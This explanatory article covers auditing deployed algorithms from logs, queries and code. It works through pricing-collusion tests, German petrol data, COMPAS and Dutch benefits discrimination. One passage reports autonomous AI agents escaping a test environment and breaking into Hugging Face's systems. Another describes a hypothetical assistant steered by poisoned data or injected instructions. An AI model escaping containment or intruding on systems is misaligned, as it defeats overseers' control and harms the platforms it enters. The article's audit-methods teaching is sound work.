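# Auditing deployed algorithms from action logs, from queries to a frozen policy, and from code and training data

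## What are the three kinds of access, and what does an auditor want to know?

An algorithm audit checks whether software that makes or shapes decisions complies with the law, meets a technical standard or does what its owner claims. The software may set prices, screen job applicants, approve loans, remove posts from social media, steer cars or answer questions. The auditor may be a regulator, an expert for a court, an academic, a journalist or a firm that the owner hires. The organisation that runs the software, called the auditee, usually controls what the auditor can see.

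An auditor may get only a record of what the algorithm did, such as the prices it charged or the applicants it turned down. With more cooperation or legal force, the auditor may get to run a copy of the algorithm on situations the auditor chooses and see what it does. The fullest access includes the source code, the model's numerical weights and the data it learned from. Pricing software that may be colluding is a good case for comparing the three, because the evidence that distinguishes a cartel from an ordinary high price lies mostly in how the software would act in situations that never arise.

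### The learner, the policy and the conduct

People use "the algorithm" to mean several different things. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, divides an automated seller into a rule that assigns a price to each situation and a learning algorithm that keeps adjusting the rule in response to profits. The rule is the policy, which turns the situation a deployed algorithm faces into an action. The state is everything the policy takes into account when it chooses. If a policy responds only to last week's prices and the day of the week, those make up its state, and a fire in a rival's warehouse can affect its price only through last week's prices. "The algorithm" can also mean the policy's conduct in the market, which is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. This sequence is called the realised path, and every state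 outside it is off the path.

The same learning method can produce quite different policies. Harrington describes simulations of a market with two sellers and two prices, in which the same method ran 1,000 times for a million periods each. In 18.3% of the runs it learned to compete, with a low price in every state, and in more than half it learned some form of collusive rule. An auditor who had read all the learning code would still not know which policy a given seller was running.

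A seller's conduct depends on its rival as well as its own policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simulated sellers by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each state. They then switched the learning off, so that the policies stayed the same, and matched sellers from different pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had learned together averaged 0.67 and newly matched pairs averaged 0.13.

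Each kind of access opens up a different one of these objects:

- An action log is a record of the actions taken, sometimes with the inputs, the outcomes and the probability of each action. It captures conduct.
- Query access is the ability to give the policy chosen inputs and see its answers. It works best on a frozen policy, a fixed copy that does not learn or change during the examination.
- White-box access covers source code, model weights and internal computations. The weights hold the policy itself in numerical form, while the code may describe the policy, the learner or both.
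- Training-data access covers the data, the labels and the objective from which the learner produced the policy. An auditee can hand over the weights and withhold the data, so it is worth keeping the two apart even though they often arrive together.

Freezing is a real restriction. If the live algorithm goes on learning, a snapshot leaves out whatever it learns next.

### Two sellers, three prices, nine states

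*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies a market small enough to write out in full. Two identical sellers each choose one of three prices every period. The lowest is the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. The highest is the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, and the middle price is halfway between. Each seller remembers only the last pair of prices. That pair is the state, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. A policy assigns one price to each state, so a seller has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible policies.

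Customers respond according to a standard demand formula. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and, with a unit cost of 1, its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The competitive price comes to about 1.47, the middle price to 1.70 and the monopoly price to 1.92. Each seller earns about 0.22 per period if both charge the competitive price and 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price. The trouble, from the sellers' point of view, is that one of them can drop to the middle price while the other stays high. The undercutter then earns 0.41 and the other seller 0.22.

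In economics, collusion removes that temptation. Harrington defines it as the use of strategies that reward a seller for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. High prices alone do not qualify, since a government price floor would produce them too. A simple collusive policy in the nine-state market charges the monopoly price if both sellers charged it last period or both charged the competitive price, and charges the competitive price in the other seven states. If both sellers run this policy and one undercuts the other, it gains about 0.07 at once. Next period both charge the competitive price, which costs the undercutter 0.11, and after that both return to the monopoly price. Undercutting is therefore not worthwhile for any seller that values next period's profit at more than about 63% of this period's, and simulations in this field commonly set the figure at 95%.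 So neither seller undercuts, the seven punishing entries are never used, and the threat of punishment leaves no trace in the prices.

Now take an auditor with a log of this market. It contains one state, both sellers at the monopoly price, over and over. That settles one entry of the nine and leaves 3⁸ = 6,561 policies for each seller that fit the log equally well. One of them is the punishing policy above. Another charges the monopoly price in all nine states and would let a rival undercut it for ever without any response. The first is collusion by Harrington's definition and the second is closer to a pair of badly tuned programs that have never tried a lower price. (A real log is rarely this bare. Costs move, programs experiment and prices wobble, which adds information and also adds innocent explanations.)

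In human cartels, the missing entries are out of reach because they are in managers' heads. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in a policy article in *Science*, argue that software changes this because investigators can test a pricing program in a controlled setting, push it off its path and watch the response. Most of the same economists had already done so in a simulated market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), they found that Q-learning sellers reached high prices without communicating, and that a forced price cut set off a temporary price war, followed by a gradual return to the old level.

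That price war may not be a punishment, though it looks like one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern on frozen policies, then forced one seller to raise its price instead of cutting it. The rival's price fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it had after a cut. They also computed each seller's most profitable departure, which on average earned 17.5% more than compliance, so the policies' response was a kind of retaliation that did not deter undercutting. An auditor who finds a low price in the entry after an undercut therefore knows how the policy responds, but still has to work out whether undercutting would be profitable.

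### Five questions an audit may have to answer

*What happened?* is a question about conduct, and an auditor can answer it from a log to the extent that the log is complete and accurate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a British survey of ways to audit social media platforms, gives the example of the proportion of search results that contained a certain term. An auditor can establish facts of this kind by collecting what the platform displays.

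An auditor may want to know what would have happened under different circumstances, such as whether a seller would have cut its price if its rival had, or whether a bank would have approved the same applicant with a different postcode. The auditor can answer such questions directly by querying a frozen policy, provided they can supply the right input. They can also learn some of this from records alone. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that a regulator can run on the data a pricing algorithm collects, and sellers whose algorithms have colluded on high prices cannot pass it. Querying alone cannot show what prices would have been in a competitive market, because that also requires knowledge of demand and costs, which are hard to observe.

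*How does the system work?* This question adds little about behaviour in the nine-state market, because the list of nine prices is the whole policy. It adds more as the number of states grows, which happens quickly. If each of n sellers has m prices and remembers l periods, there are m^(n×l) states. Two sellers with fifteen prices have 225 states with one period of memory and 50,625 with two. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of a large language model's possible inputs, so looking inside the model becomes a way to learn about the untried ones.

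An auditor may want to know why an algorithm came to work the way it does. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, instructions that an attacker inserted into its input, an update to the model or a weak check on its transactions. The firm can examine its logs and prompts, but only the company that built the model can test whether the training data was poisoned. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs has to infer the cause from them.

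*What did anyone intend?* The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reading code to answer this question, since code can reveal the objective that the designers set. That helps when the objective itself is suspect. It would not help much in Harrington's central example, where two managers independently install software that maximises profit, neither foresees collusion, and the software has the same objective as any competitive seller. Evidence of what people wanted or knew comes from emails, contracts and interviews. It can still decide the case, because American law, as Harrington reads it, forbids agreeing to restrict competition but does not forbid high prices or even collusion as such. Eschenbaum and Meylahn concede that their own method, which maps a frozen policy's responses in every state, cannot establish agreement, intent or harm to competition.

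### Black box, white box and outside the box

Writing on AI audits takes its vocabulary for access from software testing. Most later work follows the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. White-box access gives the auditor the full system, including its weights and the freedom to retrain it. A fourth term, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system. This includes training data and, to some people's surprise, source code. A modern AI model's behaviour resides in its weights, and the code around them may be short.

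*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) keeps this scheme, treats the first three levels as cumulative, and classes logs as outside-the-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write for people investigating an incident, give the same colour terms different meanings.

| What the auditor has | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of past use | Outside-the-box | Grey-box |
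| Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Black-box | Black-box |
| Weights and internal activations | White-box | White-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | White-box |

"Grey-box audit" can mean that the auditor saw a model's output probabilities or that the auditor read a bank's server logs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this ambiguity by separately grading access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. An audit report is more useful if it names the actual materials than if it only labels the audit black-box, grey-box or white-box.

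The mismatch matters most for logs. A log is weaker evidence about a policy than black-box access, which much of the debate over how much access is enough treats as the lowest level. A black-box auditor chooses the inputs, while an auditor with a log has only the inputs that the market or the applicants produced. In the nine-state market, nine queries to each seller's frozen policy recover both policies completely, whereas the log of a smoothly running cartel recovers one entry of each. But a log records what the algorithm actually did to actual customers, which no number of queries can reveal.

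Auditors sometimes cannot query the model, even in prominent cases. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. They could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

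## What can a log of prices prove about a pricing algorithm?

A price log shows how a seller's software would have responded to a price cut only if someone made such a cut, or if the log also contains other data from which an auditor can work out the response.

### Four policies behind one log

The table lists four policies that all fit a log of constant monopoly prices in the nine-state market. In each row, both sellers run the same policy. A patient seller values profit in the next period 95% as much as profit in this one.

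| Policy | Response when a rival undercuts | What follows | Does undercutting pay a patient seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish once | Competitive price | Both return to the monopoly price | No |
| Punish for ever | Competitive price | Both stay at the competitive price | No |
| Copy the rival's last price | The rival's lower price | The sellers take turns at the lower price | No |
| Ignore the rival | Monopoly price | The undercutter can carry on | Yes |

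Copying is the hardest of the four to classify as collusion or competition, because a shop that promises to match any competitor's price does much the same thing.

The log would be much more informative if a glitch made seller 2 charge the middle price for a single period. If both sellers then punish once, the log contains three states instead of one, and the number of policies that fit seller 1's record falls from 6,561 to 729. The auditor can also use the next two periods to distinguish the four rows of the table. But the auditor has to know that the drop was a glitch. If seller 2 was responding to something outside the log, such as a delivery of cheap stock, then the state includes more than past prices and the count of entries was wrong. With two periods of memory, there would be 81 states instead of nine, and a log of constant high prices would still cover only one.

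### Prices alone: German petrol stations

Prices change in real markets, so real logs contain many price cuts and many responses to them. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, a government body. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. The data cover every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018, according to a draft of the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021).

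There was no public list of the stations that had bought the software, so the economists inferred the buyers from prices. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil shocks, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each station and measure, they found the week when a break was most likely. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists, report in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that about 20% of stations qualified and that most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

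Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. The reasoning is that a head office may subsidise the software, and that its decision has little to do with any one station's circumstances. Using this method, the study estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by roughly 15%. That estimate would be wrong if head offices changed something else about pricing at the same time.

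Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing from adopting the pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should have helped the lone stations too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

The data may also be evidence of punishment. In markets where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as one would expect if the algorithms were slowly learning that undercutting is unprofitable. But a station competing hard would also follow a price cut immediately,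 and Clark and Ershov say only that the response to price cuts is similar to punishment or price matching.

The study left open several questions that matter to a competition authority. It had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software, and the result is sensitive to the method used. The draft, which used three habits instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters. The economists did not know which software any station used, or whether competing stations bought from the same supplier, which could then coordinate prices for all its customers. They knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software, which would identify suppliers better than any amount of price data.

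Pricing algorithms can also reach high prices without learning a scheme of rewards and punishments. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) review simulations in which independent programs reached high prices because they happened to experiment in step. They say the size of the threat outside the petrol market is still disputed.

### Adding sales

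An auditor who knows a seller's costs can work out its profit from a log that includes sales. In the nine-state market, each seller at the monopoly price sells 0.36 units and earns 0.34 per period. The log has no sales at the other two prices, so it doesn't show whether the seller could have earned more by charging one of them.

If prices vary, the auditor can try to estimate demand from the variation, but this is difficult because sellers often change prices in response to demand. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher. The hotels' logs show higher prices on busier nights, and a careless reader would conclude that raising the price attracts guests. An auditor can correct for the day of the week, but not for a signal that only the pricing software receives if the auditor doesn't know the signal exists.

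A few markets don't have this problem. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, cite earlier work on procurement auctions, where the auction rules and the full set of bids show who would have won if one firm had bid differently. An ordinary shop has no record of the customers who would have bought at a lower price.

### Adding propensities

Pricing programs often choose at random among several prices to learn which ones sell. If the log records the probability with which the program chose each price it charged, called the propensity, the hotel problem is solved. Chance decided which price a particular customer saw, so the difference in sales between prices is due to the prices. The test of Hartline and colleagues depends on the propensity.

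The seller first produces a log, which Hartline and colleagues call a transcript. For every round, it lists the probability of each available price, the price the software drew, and the quantity sold, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor does not need the code, the rivals' prices or an estimate of demand. However, the seller must draw its prices from the recorded probabilities, and the researchers suggest that it could prove this with cryptography.

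The auditor then estimates sales at the prices the seller did not charge. Write xₜ(p) for the sales in round t at price p and πₜ(p) for the probability of that price. The estimate is

x̃ₜ(p) = xₜ(p) ÷ πₜ(p) if p is the price charged in round t, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a seller in the nine-state market charges the monopoly price with probability 0.8 and each of the other two prices with probability 0.1, while its rival stays at the monopoly price. To estimate sales at the middle price, the auditor records a figure for every round. When the seller charges the middle price, it sells 0.59, and the auditor records 0.59 ÷ 0.1 = 5.9. In the other rounds, about nine in ten, the auditor records 0. Each figure is wrong on its own, but over many rounds they average 0.59, the correct quantity. If the seller charges a price less often, the non-zero figures are larger and rarer, so the average takes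 longer to settle.

With estimated sales at every price, the auditor can calculate calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. For a seller with unit cost c over T rounds,

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ E[(σ(p) − c) × xₜ(σ(p)) − (p − c) × xₜ(p)].

Here σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge the middle price whenever you would have charged the monopoly price", and E averages over the prices the software might have drawn in that round. In practice, the auditor finds the best replacement for each price separately and adds up the gains.

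Allowing a different replacement for each price matters when a seller has private information. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, seller 1 can recognise customers who are unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn it more than this pair, so it passes a test against the best single price. But it would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping 0.30, which calibrated regret detects. Hartline, Wang and Zhang later showed that the problem can arise without private information. One seller can steer another's ordinary learning program to high prices, so that both earn more than they would in competition and still pass the single-price test.

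A seller at the monopoly price in the nine-state market has a calibrated regret of about 0.07 per period, excluding its experiments. This is the immediate gain from undercutting a rival whose price does not change. The calculation leaves out what happens in later periods, including the loss of 0.11 that a punishing rival would inflict, so all four policies in the table above have the same regret.

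So the test checks whether the seller is passing up profit it could have earned, without recovering the missing entries of the policy or determining how the seller would respond to an undercut. A cartel member that forgoes the profit for fear of punishment fails, and so does a badly tuned program that has not found it. Hartline and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. Learning methods with low calibrated regret are well known and easy to adopt, so in their view a law could require them without hurting honest sellers. On the theoretical side, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that if every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain in the current round by departing from its chosen price.

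A log with propensities can also reveal a seller's policy. If both sellers give each price a probability of at least 0.1, every pair of prices has at least a 1% chance of occurring in each period. Within 1,000 periods the auditor will almost certainly have seen all nine pairs, and the probabilities recorded after each pair show how the seller usually responds to it. This works if the market is tiny and the policy doesn't change. It shows only how a seller responds, though, and the regret test needs far more data because it has to estimate profits.

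### Costs, the pass rule and the number of rounds

The auditor usually does not know the seller's cost, and the seller has a motive to exaggerate it. The auditor therefore sets a range of plausible costs, estimates the regret at each, and uses the lowest estimate. In doing so, the auditor gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by assuming the most favourable plausible cost.

The auditor then adds a margin of error. If the software gives every price a probability of at least π in every round, and π is the exact minimum each time, the margin is

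δ = k × p̄ × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) ÷ T),

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price and α the accepted risk of a wrong verdict. The seller passes if its lowest estimated regret plus δ is no more than twice a target r set by the regulator. Given enough rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every believable cost fails with the same probability. Between r and 2r there is no guarantee either way. A seller with too short a log fails because its margin is too wide, so the burden of producing data falls on the seller.

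To find how many rounds bring the margin down to a chosen size ε, solve for T:

T = ln(2k²/α) × 2(kp̄/ε)² × (1/π + 1)².

This is the sample-size formula of Hartline and colleagues. Their theorem leaves ε undefined, but the proof needs the margin to be no more than half the target, so a target of 0.1 means ε = 0.05. With three prices, a highest price of 1 and α = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

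| Minimum probability of each price | ε = 0.1 (target regret 0.2) | ε = 0.05 (target regret 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 million rounds | 5.1 million rounds |
| 0.01 | 108 million rounds | 432 million rounds |

A shop that drew a new price every minute would need almost ten years to reach 5.1 million rounds. A website that draws a new price for every visitor could reach that number much sooner. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

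Even these figures understate how many rounds the test needs, because a target of 0.1 is lax. If we rescale the nine-state market so that its highest price is 1, the cartel's regret falls from 0.07 to about 0.04, which passes. To be confident of failing the cartel, the regulator would have to set the target at half the cartel's regret. The formula then gives about 145 million rounds at a minimum probability of 0.1 and 12 billion at 0.01, assuming the seller's cost is known.

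These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. They come from an inequality that holds for any pattern of demand, and ordinary markets are easier than the worst case. A seller with no estimated regret could pass with a sixteenth of the rounds, about 320,000 for a target of 0.1 and a minimum probability of 0.1. With any fewer, a seller exploring at that minimum rate would fail, because estimated regret is never below zero and the margin alone would exceed the limit. A test that used less data would need a different margin, and Hartline and colleagues leave the search for such a test to future work.

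Software that does not experiment enough can be adapted to ignore its own calculation and pick a price uniformly at random in a fraction kπ of rounds, where k is the number of prices and π is the minimum probability of each. With three prices and a minimum probability of 0.1, that is 30% of rounds. Hartline and colleagues prove that this adds at most kπ to regret when the highest price is 1. That bound is 0.3 here, three times the target. The actual loss can be much smaller. A competitive seller in the nine-state market would lose about 6% of its profit if its rival did not react. Lowering the minimum probability to 0.01 cuts random rounds to 3% but increases the number of rounds needed more than eightyfold, so the regulator has to trade lost profit against a much longer experiment.

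### Prices the seller never tried

Hartline, Wang and Zhang aimed to remove the requirement that a seller try every price. A seller may avoid some prices because it knows they would do poorly, prefers 2.99 to 3.00, or dislikes the number 13. Many sellers also have no record of their propensities. If the software changes its propensities slowly, the auditor can approximate them by counting how often each price appeared over a period, but prices that the seller never charged will have a count of zero.

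The refined test replaces regret with pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the log. It makes one assumption about demand, that raising a price never increases sales. For an untried price, the auditor uses the estimated sales at the nearest lower price the software might have charged in that round. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, except that the minimum probability π now applies only to the prices in use.

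This does not help a seller that never varies its price. Suppose an honest seller in the nine-state market charges the competitive price of 1.47 in every period and earns 0.22. Its log does not rule out that it would have sold just as much at 1.92. Its pessimistic regret is therefore 0.21, whatever its cost, and it fails any reasonably strict test. To pass, it has to charge a higher price occasionally and show that sales fall. The requirement is harsh, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that, given enough data, no test that reliably fails sellers with high regret can be more lenient than theirs.

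### What a pass leaves open

The test evaluates only one run of the algorithm. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller that secretly flips a coin on the first day to decide whether to install a collusive program or a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, the seller passes, and they think it should, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They also prove that no method can estimate the regret of the whole arrangement from a log, because the log has no data on the program the seller didn't run. A pass therefore gives no assurance about what the same software would do in another market or next year.

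The test also uses only one seller's prices at a time. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no test of a single firm's prices can detect some forms of coordination, in which each firm's prices look competitive and only the pattern across firms is suspicious.

The most practical weakness is that the auditor has to give sellers the benefit of the doubt about their costs. In the nine-state market, the monopoly price has a regret of 0.07 at the sellers' true cost of 1. As the assumed cost rises, undercutting looks less attractive, and the regret reaches zero at a cost of about 1.33. If the auditor's range of believable costs extends that far, the auditor can't distinguish any member of the cartel from an honest seller with high costs.

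Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that chose among 19 prices for a million rounds. Both used a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of past prices, so neither could punish the other, and both programs had the correct costs. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, where competition would have produced 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would fail this seller, and an auditor who thought 0.3 believable would pass it. (They compared the estimates directly with the threshold. If the programs spread their experiments evenly over the 19 prices, the full margin of error would have required more than a quadrillion rounds, although the estimates from a million followed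 much the same pattern as the regret calculated from true demand.)

American antitrust law judges a practice either under a per se rule, which condemns it outright, or under the rule of reason, which calls for an inquiry into its purpose and effects. Hartline, Wang and Zhang propose their test as a per se rule, under which a seller that fails has broken the law. But they concede that where costs are uncertain, the regulator also needs a rule-of-reason inquiry into what the product actually costs to supply. For software bought from an outside supplier, they suggest a simpler remedy of making the program log the cost that the seller entered.

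## What can records of past decisions show about discrimination?

An auditor needs less from a log to look for discrimination than to look for collusion. The algorithm has already made the decisions at issue, often thousands of them, and the log may list each one with the person's race, sex or nationality. The auditor can then count how often the algorithm turned down members of each group. If the log also records later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, the auditor can count the algorithm's mistakes too.

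### Two measures of a gap

Suppose a lender normally refuses applicants its algorithm predicts will default. For one month it lends to everyone as an experiment, so it learns which of the 200 applicants default. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm predicted default, applicant defaulted | 15 | 30 |
| Algorithm predicted default, applicant repaid | 16 | 18 |
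| Algorithm predicted repayment, applicant defaulted | 5 | 10 |
| Algorithm predicted repayment, applicant repaid | 64 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Statisticians call each group's column a confusion matrix. The simplest measure to compute from the two matrices is the statistical parity difference (SPD), the rate at which the algorithm gives a certain answer to the disadvantaged group minus the rate for the other group. The algorithm would refuse 48% of group B and 31% of group A, so the SPD for refusals is 0.48 − 0.31 = 0.17.

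The average odds difference, or AOD, compares mistakes instead:

AOD = ½ × [(FPR_B − FPR_A) + (TPR_B − TPR_A)].

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good payers who the algorithm predicted would default, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of defaulters it correctly identified. The FPR is 18/60 = 0.30 in group B and 16/80 = 0.20 in group A, and the TPR is 0.75 in both. The AOD is therefore ½ × (0.10 + 0) = 0.05. Zero means parity on either measure, and both measures change sign if the auditor counts approvals instead of refusals.

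The two measures differ here mainly because more of group B defaults. If the algorithm wrongly refused only 12 of group B's good payers, the AOD would be zero but the SPD would still be 0.11. The AOD can also be zero when an algorithm is worse for group B on both counts, if it wrongly refuses more of group B's good payers and misses more of group B's defaulters by the same margin.

An auditor can't tell from either number why the gap exists. The SPD could be 0.17 because the algorithm penalised group B directly, because it relied on postcodes, or because it looked only at income and group B earned less. The auditor can compare applicants with similar incomes only if the log includes their incomes.

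### The people the lender refused

In an ordinary month the lender refuses the 79 people it expects to default, and nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The auditor can still calculate the SPD because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, parity of decisions doesn't depend on outcomes. But the AOD could be anything from −0.21 to 0.37, depending on how many of the 79 would have repaid, so the auditor can't tell which group the algorithm's mistakes hurt more.

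The full table shows that the algorithm wrongly refuses more of group B's good payers. An auditor who saw only the people who got loans might instead conclude that it is too lenient towards group B, because 10 of that group's 52 borrowers defaulted (19%), against 5 of 69 in group A (7%). *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that evaluating a model on the selected population can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

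Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with a statistical model, which they call reject inference. This works if refused applicants behave like approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics, which is hard to check without lending to some of those refused. A more cautious auditor reports the range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops such an approach to test whether any admissible pattern of missing outcomes would put the algorithm among the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness.

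Randomisation helps here as it does with prices. If the lender approves a random tenth of the people it would normally refuse, the auditor can count each of these borrowers ten times and estimate the full table. But judges can hardly release defendants at random, and bail is one of the standard examples of the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that a risk score is meant to predict.

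Auditors sometimes lack outcomes by group even when they have the model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, ran experiments on a model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for fraud. The newsroom could test whether women got higher scores than men, but not whether fraud investigators had found more fraud among women.

### COMPAS and the choice of measure

COMPAS is a risk score, sold by the American company Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it from records alone. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They treated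 a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

Their tables cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and give these rates:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among all defendants | 59% | 35% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
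| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

The statistical parity difference (SPD) is 0.24 and the average odds difference (AOD) is 0.21, which are large gaps. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was unbiased because it classified Black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

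Both sides could point to the same table, and arithmetic explains why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends and v the share of its medium and high scorers who do. Then

FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If COMPAS had had the same v (0.61) and the same true positive rate (0.63) for both groups, the reoffending rates of 51% and 39% would still have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. An imperfect score can't equalise v, the true positive rate and the false positive rate while the reoffending rates differ. The records show how large each gap is, but someone has to decide which gap matters, and that depends on what the score is for. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the score's apparently correct predictions reflect differences in policing rather than in conduct.

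ProPublica also looked for an explanation of the gap. Among defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history, type of charge and later record of reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This rules out some innocent explanations but not all, because the comparison used only a few characteristics and the score draws on 137 questions. ProPublica noted at the time that outsiders could not see what was driving the disparity because Northpointe did not publish its calculations.

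The data also contained a mistake. ProPublica dropped people it had followed for less than two years if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica's main finding survived partly because it used the false positive rate, which barely changed because it is calculated only among people who did not reoffend. The share of medium and high scorers who reoffended did change, because it depends on both groups. If the error rates stay exactly the same, correcting the mistake lowers that share from 61% to about 52%.

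### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch benefits office pursued parents harshly for small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims. Dozens of people complained to the national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, that the office had singled them out because of their origin. The institute demanded the office's records and published its analysis in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

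The records covered every recipient, 527,838 people in 2014 and 664,036 in 2018. The institute's staff analysed them at the benefits office, on the office's laptops. They counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989. In 2014, one of the office's tools, a risk model that picked claims for manual checks, selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33% of those of Dutch origin.

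The SPD is 0.024, a tenth of the COMPAS figure, because the model selected few people from either group. But recipients of foreign origin were eight times as likely to face a check. An auditor who reports only the difference can make a large disparity look trivial when the event is rare. The institute reported odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of selection by the other's. They were 8.39 for 2014 and 5.74 for 2018.

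The gap in checks of all kinds persisted when the institute compared parents of the same sex, with the same type of childcare or with similar numbers of children. The institute called this a rough first analysis and did not investigate the causes, or whether the selected parents had made more mistakes. European case law didn't require it to, because a substantial statistical gap is enough to presume discrimination. The benefits office then has to prove in each case that the gap has another cause or a good justification. By the 2024–25 parliamentary session, the institute had found discrimination in six individual cases, and the government still intended to contest others one by one, according to an exchange in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

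Evidence of the cause came from Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), which reports that the authorities used nationality as one of their risk factors. A table of selection rates could not have established which factors they used.

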